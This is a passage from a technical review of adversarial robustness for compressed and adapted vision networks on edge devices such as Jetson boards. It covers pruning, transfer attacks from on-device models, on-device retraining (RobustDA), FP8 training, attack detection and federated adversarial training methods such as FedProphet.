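In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) compared filter pruning with ordinary distillation on ResNets that had no adversarial training. The distilled networks resisted attacks much better than the pruned ones, and also did better on pictures from another source, such as webcam images after training on catalogue photographs. On that second test, a network of 4.5 million parameters averaged 66.2 per cent when pruned from a ResNet-18 but only 20.1 per cent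 when pruned from the larger ResNet-152.

That result seems to count against training a large network and pruning it heavily. But Shen and colleagues ranked filters by the size of their weights and retrained without attacks on a dataset of about 4,100 pictures, whereas the studies with favourable results made robustness part of the pruning. The safest reading is that starting from a large network helps only if the compression step is designed to preserve robustness.

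### Network size, energy and carbon

Wong and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 50.7 per cent robust accuracy with seven-step PGD. It has about 11 million parameters, which take up about 11 megabytes in 8-bit form. That fits on a phone or a Jetson board but is roughly ten times too large for a typical microcontroller.

More computation buys surprisingly little at the upper end. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 robust CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps and the amount of training data as well as the size, and tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. For the best networks at each level of training computation $C$, they fitted

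$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{\,0.01}$$

An exponent this small means that ten times the computation raises robust accuracy by a factor of 1.023, for example from 57 to 58.3 per cent. Going from 57 to about 60 per cent would take roughly 130 times the computation. The fit is moderately good ($R^2 = 0.76$), and the best network reached 60.1 per cent. Extra training images, even synthetic ones from a generative model, helped considerably more than extra computation. With a million of these images, network size also mattered more.

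Extrapolating this curve to much smaller networks would be a mistake. It predicts that cutting computation a hundredfold would lose less than 5 per cent of the robust accuracy, which would make tiny robust networks easy to build. But the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD on MNIST learned nothing, while the network with 16 and 32 filters that Wong and colleagues verified did well on the same task. The minimum size for robustness on simple digits lies somewhere between the two. Colour photographs surely need more capacity, but none of the 320 networks is small enough to show how much.

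Energy use grows almost in proportion to computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that carbon emissions scale with computation to the power of 0.95, so 130 times the computation would release about 100 times as much carbon dioxide. Training their largest network with ten attack steps for 400 epochs took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each GPU draws 300 watts, near its rated maximum, the run uses about 730 kilowatt-hours, including the 58 per cent that Debenedetti and colleagues add for cooling and other overheads. At their rates for the United States, this costs 87 dollars in electricity and emits about 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

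By the same arithmetic, the six-minute run of Wong and colleagues on a 250-watt graphics card emits about 24 grams. Its robust accuracy is lower, at 45 per cent against PGD, and would probably be lower still against AutoAttack. The large run emits about 17,000 times as much for a gain of perhaps 15 to 20 percentage points. These estimates leave out failed runs and the search for good settings. Debenedetti and colleagues used more than ten thousand GPU hours and still fell short of one published result they tried to reproduce, reaching 59.9 per cent instead of 63.6.

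Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024), in *Towards Sustainable SecureML*, claim a direct link between a network's robustness and its carbon emissions, but their evidence is thin. They measured a small MNIST network on a single processor without a GPU, and the robust version emitted more, by up to 47 per cent in the FGSM tests. But the reported emissions also rise steadily with the perturbation budget, even though an FGSM step requires the same arithmetic at any budget. The increases are nearly equal, which suggests that the meter was recording a running total. The number of passes and the measured training time are better guides for planning.

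### When server and device run versions of the same network

Companies often keep the large network on a server and ship a compressed version to phones or cameras, where anyone who owns the device can analyze it. Transfer attacks, in which images made against one network fool another, worked even on the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. Images made against the compressed version may likewise fool the server model, because the two networks are unusually similar.

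Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much access to a device model helps an attacker fool the server model it was made from. They tested 19 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with device models made by six techniques, including quantisation, pruning and distillation. Without the device model, an attacker has to send the server thousands of test pictures to make a single adversarial example, which takes time and may get the account blocked. With it, the attacker needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries. In the worst cases, images made entirely on the device model were as effective against the server model as images made on the server model itself.

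The risk was greater when the two networks were more similar. Compression methods that need little compute and stay close to the original carried the most risk, while longer separate training or a different architecture reduced it. An independent device model would remove the added risk, but the company would have to maintain a second dataset and training process, and the small network would usually be less accurate. As a compromise, Hong and colleagues propose similarity-unpairing, which briefly retrains the device model with the added aim of making it less like the server model. This reduced the added risk but did not eliminate it. Attack images transferred 50 to 80 per cent less, and attackers needed two to ten times as many queries.

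Differences between a network and its compressed version create a separate weakness. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared three ImageNet networks with their 8-bit versions. Average accuracy fell by about two percentage points, but the two versions disagreed on 6 to 8 per cent of the pictures. An attacker can search for changes to a picture that fool the compressed version but leave the original's answer the same. With access to both networks, this attack succeeded on 92 to 97 per cent of pictures for quantised networks and 98 to 100 per cent for pruned ones. With access to only the quantised network on the device, it succeeded on 71 to 96 per cent.

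Such an attack is hard to notice because operators usually investigate suspicious pictures on the original network, which classifies them correctly. Hao and colleagues note that a large operator may have thousands of compressed versions in use, so checking every one takes a lot of work. They also note that robust training typically covers only the full-precision original. The obvious precaution is to measure robust accuracy again on the exact version that ships and to examine suspicious pictures on it too.

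Making the device model less similar to the server model protects the server but probably gives an attacker more disagreements between the two to exploit on the device. A company whose server model filters abusive uploads for millions of users may prefer less similar models. For the gate camera, close agreement with a well-tested original matters more, because the device's own answer triggers the alarm.

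## Adversarial retraining on a Jetson board

A network that was robust when trained on a server can lose much of that robustness in use. Snow, darkness or a new lens changes the images, and both clean and robust accuracy fall because the network never trained on anything similar. In *RobustDA*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) developed a way to restore both by retraining on the device itself. They tested it on two Nvidia Jetson boards, the AGX Xavier and the much smaller Nano.

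The motivating example is a network that reads digits. After adversarial training in the cloud, it has a clean accuracy of 97.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 88.5 per cent. On the AGX Xavier, it then has to handle 30 new domains, one after another. A domain is a set of pictures that share characteristics such as background or writing style. The new pictures have no labels. Retraining can take only about ten minutes per domain, because the device uses an outdated network until retraining finishes.

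Ordinary adaptation methods are fast enough for this. Tent, a well-known one, changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which bring the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Each layer turns a value $x$ into $\gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$. Tent recomputes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the new pictures, then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more confident, as measured by entropy. Entropy is 0.69 for a prediction split 50 to 50 between two classes and 0.33 for one split 90 to 10. Tent needs no labels and only one backward pass per batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters.

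There are also adversarial training methods that don't need labels, but Guo and colleagues found that they took 17.45 to 134.68 times as long as Tent.

### Why the two aims conflict

Ordinary adaptation strengthens any feature that helps with the new pictures, including faint textures that an attacker can change within the budget. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on such textures. Suppose raising a weight by 0.3 would improve clean accuracy, while lowering it by 0.2 would improve robustness. Training on both losses at once raises it by 0.1, which loses most of the gain in clean accuracy and still makes the network less robust. When Guo and colleagues simply added adversarial training to an adaptation method, clean accuracy fell from 81.38 to 75.90 per cent.

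The missing labels make the problem worse because PGD needs the correct label, so the device has to predict it. If it misclassifies a 7 as a 1, it will train the network to classify attacked 7s as 1s.

### Low-rank adapters

RobustDA keeps the two kinds of knowledge in separate sets of parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that originated in the fine-tuning of large language models. The original weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $h$ columns, stays frozen. Training changes only two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $h$ columns, and the layer uses

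$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank $r$ is small. For example, a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 by 3 filters can be written as a matrix with 128 rows and 1,152 columns, or 147,456 weights. An adapter of rank 4 has 4 × (128 + 1,152) = 5,120 parameters, about 3.5 per cent as many. The reduction is smaller in narrow layers. With 32 input and 32 output channels, the layer has 9,216 weights and the adapter has 1,280 parameters, or 14 per cent as many.

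RobustDA has one robust adapter, which it carries from domain to domain, and adds a new domain adapter for each change of conditions. In layer $l$ the weights are

$$W_l = W_l^0 + \alpha_l\,\hat{B}_l\hat{A}_l + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_l^{\,j} B_l^{\,j}A_l^{\,j}$$

where the matrices with hats form the robust adapter, $j$ numbers the domains so far, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each adapter counts. Before the network goes back to work, the device adds everything up into one ordinary weight matrix, so inference takes no longer than before. Storage does grow. Thirty domain adapters for the 128-channel layer have 153,600 parameters, slightly more than the layer itself, though thirty full copies would have 4.4 million. Guo and colleagues suggest merging the adapters of similar domains.

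In their tests with ranks from 2 to 16, both accuracies peaked at rank 4. They attribute this to the small amount of data per domain. An adapter with too low a rank cannot learn enough from the images, and one with too high a rank overfits.

### One round of retraining

The server first trains the network on clean images, then trains the robust adapter on attacked images while all other weights stay frozen. For each new domain, the device repeats the following steps.

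1. **Add an adapter.** At the start of the domain, every layer of the feature extractor (the network without its final classifier) gets a new domain adapter. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the network's answers do not change yet.
2. **Measure overlap.** A penalty, $L_O$, grows when the new adapter's matrix $A$ overlaps with those of the earlier domains or the robust adapter. This keeps new knowledge from overwriting old.
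3. **Guess the labels.** The device temporarily switches off the robust adapter, since robustness lowers clean accuracy, and mixes the domain adapters in whatever proportions give the lowest entropy. It keeps a picture only if the resulting network is at least 95 per cent sure of its class.
4. **Attack.** Ten-step PGD perturbs the remaining pictures, this time with the robust adapter switched on. The loss on the attacked pictures is $L_{AT}$.
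5. **Align the features.** The device maintains a small pool of pictures whose loss hardly rises under attack. A further loss, $L_{FA}$, pulls the pool's features towards those of the original training pictures, and the features of all new pictures towards those of the pool.
6. **Update.** The device adds up the three losses and changes only the new domain adapter and the robust adapter.

In a worked example by Guo and colleagues, $L_{AT}$ is 1.265, the overlap penalty $L_O$ is 279 and the alignment loss $L_{FA}$ is 1.548. With a weight of 0.005 on the overlap penalty and 1 on the alignment loss, the total is 1.265 + 1.395 + 1.548 = 4.208. In step 3, the device discards a picture because its most likely class has a probability of only 0.724.

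The pool is meant to reduce the conflict between the two aims. A picture that resists attack probably lies far from the boundary between classes, so moving other pictures towards it should help both accuracies. The printed score and the selection rule do not match. Taken literally, they would fill the pool with the most fragile pictures, so anyone reproducing the method should check this part carefully. Step 5 also requires the device to store some of the original training pictures.

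### Accuracy

Guo and colleagues compared RobustDA with 14 other methods. Three only adapt to new domains, six combine domain adaptation with adversarial training, and five are designed for both adaptation and robustness. The networks were a VGG-11, a WideResNet-16-2 and a vision transformer. They used five datasets of digits and five of objects and road signs. For the digits, they used a 20-step PGD attack with a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

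On average, RobustDA's robust accuracy was 11.41 per cent higher than that of the other methods, and its clean accuracy was 6.34 per cent higher. Guo and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. With the WideResNet on digits, the complete method reached a robust accuracy of 47.26 per cent. If the average gain applied here, the other methods would have reached about 35.9 per cent if the gain is in percentage points, or 42.4 per cent if it is relative. The average also includes three methods that were not designed for robustness, which makes RobustDA look better.

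The advantage held for six other attacks, including FGSM and Square, with an average gain of 9.62 per cent. Square is a black-box attack that had 5,000 queries per picture. It needs no gradients, which makes it a useful check for gradient masking, so the robustness is probably genuine. The robustness is still modest, since the network misclassifies more than half of the attacked digits.

The 30 domains came from only three of the five collections, and the other two served as the original training data. The three collections each supplied ten random samples in rotation, so the device received the same three kinds of picture ten times each. This repetition suits a method that stores what it has learned about every domain. The warehouse camera would benefit too, because night and snow come back, but the results are weaker evidence for conditions that are new each time.

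Guo and colleagues also tested the method by adding its parts one at a time. Training on the attack loss alone gave the lowest accuracies, and adding the overlap penalty raised both considerably. Adding the alignment loss improved clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Selecting pictures for the pool then raised both. Accuracy on earlier domains hardly changed when a new one arrived.

This work did not measure explanations. The closest evidence is a set of images showing what some of the network's filters respond to, and these look less noisy with the robust adapter than without it. The results do not show whether a saliency map for the same picture would stay the same through thirty rounds of retraining, or how faithful it would be.

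### Time, memory and energy

In the timing tests, Guo and colleagues ran each of the other methods for as many iterations as it needed to come close to RobustDA's robust accuracy, and left out the methods that could not get close. The table shows the averages for the two digit-recognition networks.

| | Jetson AGX Xavier | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 512 | 128 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 4 GB |
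| Pictures per batch | 100 | 20 |
| Speed-up over the other methods | 2.93 times | 5.42 times |
| Memory saved | 79 MB | 35 MB |
| Energy | not measured | not measured |

Guo and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 4.09 times, but the speed-up differs greatly between the boards. The memory savings are less than 1 per cent of each board's memory. Guo and colleagues explain that the weights of such small networks take up little memory, and expect larger savings for transformers. But activations usually take up most of the memory used in training, and adapters in every layer still need them for the backward pass.

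The adapters save little computation per step either. A training step with ten-step PGD takes 23 of the units used earlier, and at least 22 with frozen weights. Guo and colleagues write that the adapters remove the need for compute-heavy generation of adversarial examples, but their algorithm still runs all ten PGD steps. The speed-up must come mainly from needing fewer training steps, thanks to better labels and the pool, as they also explain in their results. One-step training would cut the 22 units to about 4 but risk catastrophic overfitting, and they did not try it with the adapters.

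Energy use can only be estimated. If the AGX Xavier draws 30 watts, a ten-minute retraining uses 5 watt-hours, roughly a third of a phone battery's capacity. At the same power, a method that takes 2.93 times as long would use about 15 watt-hours.

Bhardwaj and colleagues did measure energy, with a power meter at the wall socket, but for ordinary adaptation to noise, blur and bad weather rather than adversarial retraining. On a Jetson Xavier NX with 8 gigabytes of memory, the best compromise was a small WideResNet that only recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which still added 213 milliseconds. The most accurate option, a larger network adapted as in Tent, had a prediction error 5.6 per cent lower, but it took 220 times as long, used 114 times as much energy and ran into memory limits on the board's GPU. Adversarial retraining also needs backward passes, so large networks would probably run into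 the same limits.

The known example of defences reducing energy use depends on unusual hardware. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, measured a spiking network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, on a chip that uses power mainly when a pulse occurs. With all defences switched on, the success rate of PGD attacks fell from 82.1 to 18.7 per cent, and the energy per inference fell from 48.2 to 45.1 microjoules because the neurons fired less often. A Jetson's GPU would not save energy this way because it normally does the same arithmetic however active the network is.

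### Attacks during adaptation

Research on adapting networks on small devices has continued, but most of it does not consider attackers. *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts quantised networks without a backward pass and reports up to 16 per cent less error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. *DARDA* (Rifat, 2025) reports 1.74 times less energy use than the previous best method on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Nano. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for phones and other small devices, recommends adapting at intervals instead of continuously. One method it tested needed only 8 per cent more peak memory on a Raspberry Pi than the unadapted network. *EmbodiTTA* (2025) uses a Jetson Orin Nano to adapt networks to changes such as nightfall and fog in driving scenes. These methods might keep the gate camera accurate in winter, but their tests do not show how adaptation would affect its robustness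 to attack.

Adaptation also makes a new kind of attack possible, because anyone who controls what the camera sees can influence what the network learns. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents such an attack. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it on batches in which a set fraction of the images are adversarial. It uses transfer attacks and leaves the harder case, an attacker who follows the network's changes, for future work.

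RobustDA looks vulnerable to attacks during adaptation. Guo and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the network after it had adapted. During adaptation, the network that guesses the labels has its robust adapter switched off, which makes it the easiest version to fool. The 95 per cent threshold offers little protection, since attacked pictures often produce very confident wrong answers. Someone who held prepared pictures up to the gate camera during a retraining window might be able to teach the network wrong labels.

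### Adversarial training with 8-bit numbers

Faster arithmetic could also shorten retraining without changing the number of steps. Recent GPUs can compute with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which have an exponent and therefore cover a wider range of values than 8-bit integers. On Nvidia's Ada GPUs, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations per second. EMPATIC, a method from Ganesan's doctoral thesis *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (2024), uses FP8 for the attack steps of adversarial training.

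Gradients are often tiny, which makes them hard to represent in FP8. The smallest positive number in the FP8 format for gradients is about 0.000015, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The limit in 16-bit floating point (FP16) is about 0.00000006. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient to change each pixel, so a pixel with a zero gradient stays the same and the attack becomes weaker.

EMPATIC avoids most of this loss by working with differences. Multiplication by a weight matrix is linear, so for two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$

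$$Wx_1 = Wx_0 + W(x_1 - x_0)$$

The GPU computes the first term in 16 bits and the second in 8 bits. The second term accounts for most of the work when a group contains several pictures. The GPU treats gradients the same way during the backward pass. For example, gradient values of 0.500 and 0.503 would both round to 0.5 in FP8, which has no number between 0.5 and 0.625. Multiplying their difference of 0.003 by 1,024, to bring it into a convenient range, gives about 3.07, which rounds to 3. Dividing by 1,024 then gives 0.00293, so the second value comes out as 0.50293. To keep the differences small, Ganesan sorts the training pictures into clusters beforehand and processes similar ones together in groups of 4, 8 or 12.

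Ganesan trained three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD and tested them with AutoAttack. Training in plain FP8 lost accuracy, while EMPATIC was about as accurate as FP16. Ganesan had no GPU that supported FP8 and emulated it in software, so the thesis contains no measured FP8 speed-up. Ganesan instead timed EMPATIC on desktop and server GPUs, using 32-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones and 16-bit in place of 8-bit. Training was 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast as with 32-bit numbers alone, but switching everything to 16 bits made it 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast.

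The substitute is probably too favourable, because 16-bit arithmetic on those GPUs is in theory eight times as fast as 32-bit, whereas FP8 is only about twice as fast as FP16 on the Ada generation. Grouping and subtracting could use up much of that smaller gain. The AGX Xavier, the Nano and the Orin also have GPUs that predate FP8. Even on a newer board, the clustering would need a network trained with labels and all the pictures in advance, and the gate camera has neither. EMPATIC therefore seems better suited to training on a server.

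### Detecting attacks at run time

A device can also keep its network unchanged and try to detect attacked pictures. Bouhlal and Brust tested this in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026), using a network that marks ships in satellite pictures and runs on a Jetson AGX Orin. They altered the pictures in ten ways, including the attacks FGSM and PGD as well as blur, random noise and inverted colours. For each, they trained a separate detector on 7,000 clean and 7,000 altered pictures and tested it on 3,000 of each kind.

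They compared three sources of evidence: the picture itself, described by texture, frequency content, brightness and similar statistics; the network's output and running time; and the board's power draw, temperature and processor load. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random disturbed picture a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

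The image statistics reached an AUC of 1.0 for every perturbation. The network's behaviour gave 0.89 for PGD and 0.71 for FGSM, and the hardware readings stayed at about 0.5. Bouhlal and Brust suspect that the hardware result is partly due to the monitoring tool, which records the load of the whole system and not just that of the network. They cite an earlier study that used cache misses to detect up to 99.25 per cent of attacks, so finer measurements might work better.

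Even with an AUC of 1.0, the detector can still make errors when it classifies each picture as attacked or clean. It missed 6 of 3,000 pictures attacked with FGSM and raised 14 false alarms on 3,000 clean ones. At that rate, a gate camera that checks one picture per second would produce about 400 false alarms a day.

The near-perfect results also come from favourable conditions. Each detector was tested only on the kind of disturbance it had trained on, and the attacks were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the detector can add it to the loss and search for a change that fools both networks. The picture statistics include file size and the error after JPEG compression, which may partly reflect how the disturbed copies were saved. Bouhlal and Brust do not report how much time or energy the detector needs, but most of the statistics require little computation compared with PGD,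 so the detector could probably run alongside the main network.

When a detector rejects a picture, the device has no answer for it. That may be acceptable at the gate if an operator can look at the rejected pictures. A detector could also keep suspicious pictures out of the retraining set, and RobustDA has no comparable check. But the detector would first have to learn to distinguish an attack from a change in the weather. Bouhlal and Brust counted blur and noise as attacks in their tests, and retraining is supposed to handle these kinds of change.

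## Federated adversarial training on devices with too little memory

Federated learning lets many devices train one network together, with a server averaging their weights after each round. In federated adversarial training, each device also adds adversarial perturbations to its own images, usually with PGD, before training on them. Using many devices gives the network more varied images than a single device could collect, but every device must be able to run the training.

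*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers phones and small computers with too little memory to train the whole network. Training VGG16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 takes 302 megabytes of memory, but the weakest devices have only about 60 megabytes available.

The simplest solution is to use a smaller network, but it is less accurate. With a fifth of the memory, a small network reached 66.6 per cent clean and 54.3 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 79.7 and 56.8 for VGG16. Another option is to have the well-equipped devices train against attacks while the rest train normally. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, tried this with a smaller VGG network. When only 20 per cent of the devices trained against attacks, robust accuracy fell from 33.3 to 19.2 per cent.

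### Memory swapping

Swapping lets a device train a network that does not fit in its memory. The device keeps some of the weights, optimiser values and activations in external storage, such as flash, and loads them when a layer uses them. Storage is much slower than working memory, and every pass through the network requires new transfers.

The Jetson TX2, an older embedded GPU board in the FedProphet study, has a peak speed of 1.3 trillion operations per second and a storage bandwidth of 1.5 gigabytes per second. A forward pass through VGG16 takes about 20 billion operations, or about 15 milliseconds at peak speed. If the pass also has to move 150 megabytes, the transfer takes about 100 milliseconds. An ordinary training step has one forward and one backward pass, so its transfers take about 0.2 seconds. Ten-step PGD adds twenty passes, which raises the transfer time to about 2.2 seconds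 per batch.

Swapping already takes most of the time, and the attack makes the device swap eleven times as often. Because the attack also multiplies the computation, swapping's share of the total time does not grow much. *FTTE* (2025), a paper on ordinary federated learning, reports that swapping also heats small devices.

### Why smaller sub-networks fail

Earlier methods avoid swapping by giving each device a network that fits in its memory. In some, each device can have a different, smaller architecture, and the server merges the trained networks by distillation. Others, such as FedRolex, give each device a slice of the large network. A device with 20 per cent of the required memory trains about 20 per cent of the filters in every layer, and the server averages each weight over the devices that trained it.

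Both approaches suffer from objective inconsistency: the devices minimise a different loss from that of the whole network. Suppose a network raises an alarm when the outputs of two filters add up to more than 1. One device trains with only the first filter and another with only the second. On an empty picture, an attack can raise either filter's output to at most 0.6, so both sub-networks resist it. In the assembled network, the two outputs add up to 1.2 and trigger a false alarm. Neither device could find this weakness during training because it never ran both filters together.

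In tests by Tang and colleagues, training slices of VGG16 with FedRolex gave 67.1 per cent clean accuracy and 54.1 per cent robust accuracy. The small network achieved almost identical accuracies with the same memory, so the larger network brought no real benefit.

### Training one module at a time

FedProphet splits the network by depth instead. Each device trains a module made of a few complete layers, and the modules run in sequence in the finished network.

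1. The server adds layers to the first module until the next one would exceed the memory of the weakest device, then starts a new module. VGG16 ends up in seven modules that need between 33 and 59 megabytes each.
2. The first module gets a temporary exit, a single linear layer that guesses the class from the module's output. The devices train the module and its exit against attacks on the pictures.
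3. When accuracy stops improving, the server freezes the module. Its outputs, called features, become the inputs of the second module.
4. The devices train the second module with a new exit. PGD now perturbs the features instead of the pixels.
5. The process continues to the last module, which ends in the network's real classifier.

The attack rounds run only through the module being trained, which saves computation as well as memory. But the exit's loss can miss a weakness in the module. For example, if a module outputs two numbers and its exit uses only the first, an attack could change the second enormously without affecting the exit's loss, and the next module might depend on that second number.

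FedProphet therefore has to limit how far an attack can move the features. Penalising the movement directly would require the device to store activations for both the clean and the attacked input, which is equivalent to doubling the batch. The method instead adds a penalty on the size of the features:

$$\min_{w_m,\,W_m,\,b_m}\;\max_{\|\delta_{m-1}\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(W_m^{T}z_m+b_m,\;y\big)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_m\|_2^2\Big]$$

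Here $z_m$ is the output of module $m$ for the attacked features $z_{m-1}+\delta_{m-1}$, $w_m$ are the module's weights, and $W_m$ and $b_m$ belong to the exit. The second term makes the loss strongly convex in the features, so it curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as a parabola of strength $\mu$. A large movement of the features would then have to raise the loss noticeably. If no allowed attack raises the loss by more than $c$, and $g$ is the slope of the loss at the clean features, then

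$$\|\Delta z_m\|_2\;\le\;\frac{g}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu}+\frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

With $g=0.1$, $c=0.2$ and $\mu=1$, the features can move by at most 0.74. If the next module withstands every change up to that size, and the same holds for every later module, the whole network is robust to attacks on the picture.

This guarantee is much weaker in practice. The experiments used $\mu=0.00001$ because values of 0.0001 and above could disrupt training. If the penalty were the only source of curvature, the limit in the example would be about 20,000 instead of 0.74. Raising $\mu$ from zero to 0.00001 improved robust accuracy only slightly, though Tang and colleagues point out that the exit's own loss usually adds some curvature. They also train later modules against smaller changes than the proof requires, because large changes reduced accuracy. PGD can also only estimate $c$. So although the proof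 gives a reason for the design, the evidence that a trained network is robust comes from attacking it.

A second result gives conditions that limit objective inconsistency. If the exit's loss and the full network's loss are both smooth and barely rise under attack, their slopes with respect to the features are small. The difference between the slopes is then small too, though they can still point in opposite directions.

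### Coordination by the server

The server sets the strength of the attack on the features by multiplying the average movement that the devices measured at the output of the previous module by a factor. After each round, it compares the current module's ratio of clean to robust accuracy with the previous module's final ratio. It raises the factor by 0.1 if the current ratio is more than 5 per cent higher, and lowers it by 0.1 if the ratio is more than 5 per cent lower. For example, if the previous module finished at 70 per cent clean and 50 per cent robust accuracy, its ratio was 1.4. If the current module stands at 72 and 45 per cent, its ratio is 1.6, so the server raises the factor to strengthen the attack.

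The server also gives better-equipped devices several consecutive modules to train together. These devices, the "prophets" of the method's name, use an exit further along the network, which brings their loss closer to that of the full network. Their modules must fit in memory and take no longer to train than a single module on the slowest device. A device three times as fast as the slowest can therefore train modules that need up to three times the computation of that single module. Finally, the server averages each module over the devices that trained it.

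### Accuracy, memory and time

Tang and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet34 on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes. They divided the pictures among 100 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. About 80 per cent of each device's pictures came from a fifth of the classes. They used ten-step PGD for training and twenty-step PGD for testing, both with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results when all types of device were equally common.

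| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with swapping | 79.7% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 19.8% |
| Small network | 66.6% | 54.3% | 25.6% | 13.5% |
| FedRolex | 67.1% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| FedRBN | 84.8% | 42.9% | 78.4% | 3.1% |
| FedProphet | 77.8% | 59.2% | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| FedProphet without extra modules for stronger devices | 71.7% | 57.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

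FedRBN lets weak devices train on clean pictures and transfers robustness to these devices through the batch-normalisation statistics of stronger ones. It was by far the most accurate method on clean pictures, but it lost almost all of its robustness on Caltech-256. The two methods that merge different architectures by distillation did worse than FedRolex on both datasets.

FedProphet came close to the accuracy of training the whole network while using about 20 per cent of the memory. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher, but this seems to come partly from trading away some clean accuracy. Without the automatic adjustment of the attack, clean accuracy was 79.0 per cent and robust accuracy was 57.0 per cent, almost the same as when training the whole network. When weak devices were more common, robust accuracy on Caltech-256 dropped to 14.9 per cent, about a quarter lower than when training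 the whole network.

The last row of the table matters for uniform sets of devices. If a hundred identical gate cameras trained together, none would be fast enough to take on extra modules. Without extra modules, FedProphet did worse than training the small network on Caltech-256 but kept an advantage on CIFAR-10.

In the equal setting, FedProphet reportedly trained 2.4 times as fast as whole-network training with swapping on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256. It took about 26 hours on CIFAR-10 and 10 hours on Caltech-256, which implies about 61 and 108 hours for the whole network. In the setting with more weak devices, the reported speed-ups were 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 times on Caltech-256.

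These times come from emulated devices, not real phones or boards. Tang and colleagues based the emulation on the peak speed, memory and storage bandwidth of ten products per dataset, including the Jetson TX2 and the GPU of the A12 phone chip. They reduced speed and memory at random to imitate other running programs, leaving at most a fifth of the memory free. The memory requirements come from a formula that counts weights, gradients, optimiser values and activations. The team did train the networks whose accuracies it reports, but with simulated devices. The paper gives no energy figures.

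The times also leave out communication. Training the whole network took 500 rounds, while FedProphet allows up to 500 for each of its seven modules. A device uploads only the modules it has trained, so the total data sent may be similar, but the server might have to gather devices several times as often. On a slow or unreliable connection, this could offset much of the time saved on CIFAR-10.

### What changed since FADE

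FADE, an earlier method, gave each module a temporary exit and trained it on adversarially perturbed features. But each device picked one of its modules at random in every round, so the inputs of later modules kept shifting as earlier ones changed. FedProphet trains the modules in order and freezes each one before training the next.

FADE assumed that a linear exit makes the loss strongly convex, and it penalized the exit's weights. FedProphet corrects this assumption, because a linear exit guarantees only ordinary convexity. It also penalizes the features instead of the weights.

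In the FADE experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixed group of devices with one to four modules each reached 65.5 per cent clean and 32.0 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 64.7 and 33.3 when every device trained the whole network. Tang and colleagues reported that using four modules cut memory by more than 70 per cent, but they counted only the parameters a device has to load and not the stored activations, so the figure is weak evidence that training would fit on a real device. They measured computation in arithmetic operations and did not time any hardware. FedProphet's figures are still estimates, but they are more useful because they include activations and storage speed.

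### Measurements on real hardware

Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, timed federated adversarial training on real devices, including a Jetson AGX Orin. They fine-tune vision transformers pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Lorica adds low-rank adapters, as RobustDA does, but freezes the matrix $A$ and trains only $B$. To update $B$, the device needs to store only the few values that $A$ outputs, not the adapter's full input. The devices share the adapters but keep their final classifiers private, so each device can adapt to its own mix of classes. Afterwards, each device retrains a few layers on clean pictures to recover accuracy.

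The table compares Lorica with ordinary federated adversarial training of the whole transformer. The times are for one epoch on the Orin.

| Network | Memory, whole network | Memory, Lorica | Time, whole network | Time, Lorica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (small) | 1.04 GB | 0.63 GB | 990 s | 770 s |
| ViT-B (medium) | 4.86 GB | 2.73 GB | 1,130 s | 800 s |
| ViT-L (large) | 11.43 GB | 5.37 GB | 2,410 s | 1,380 s |

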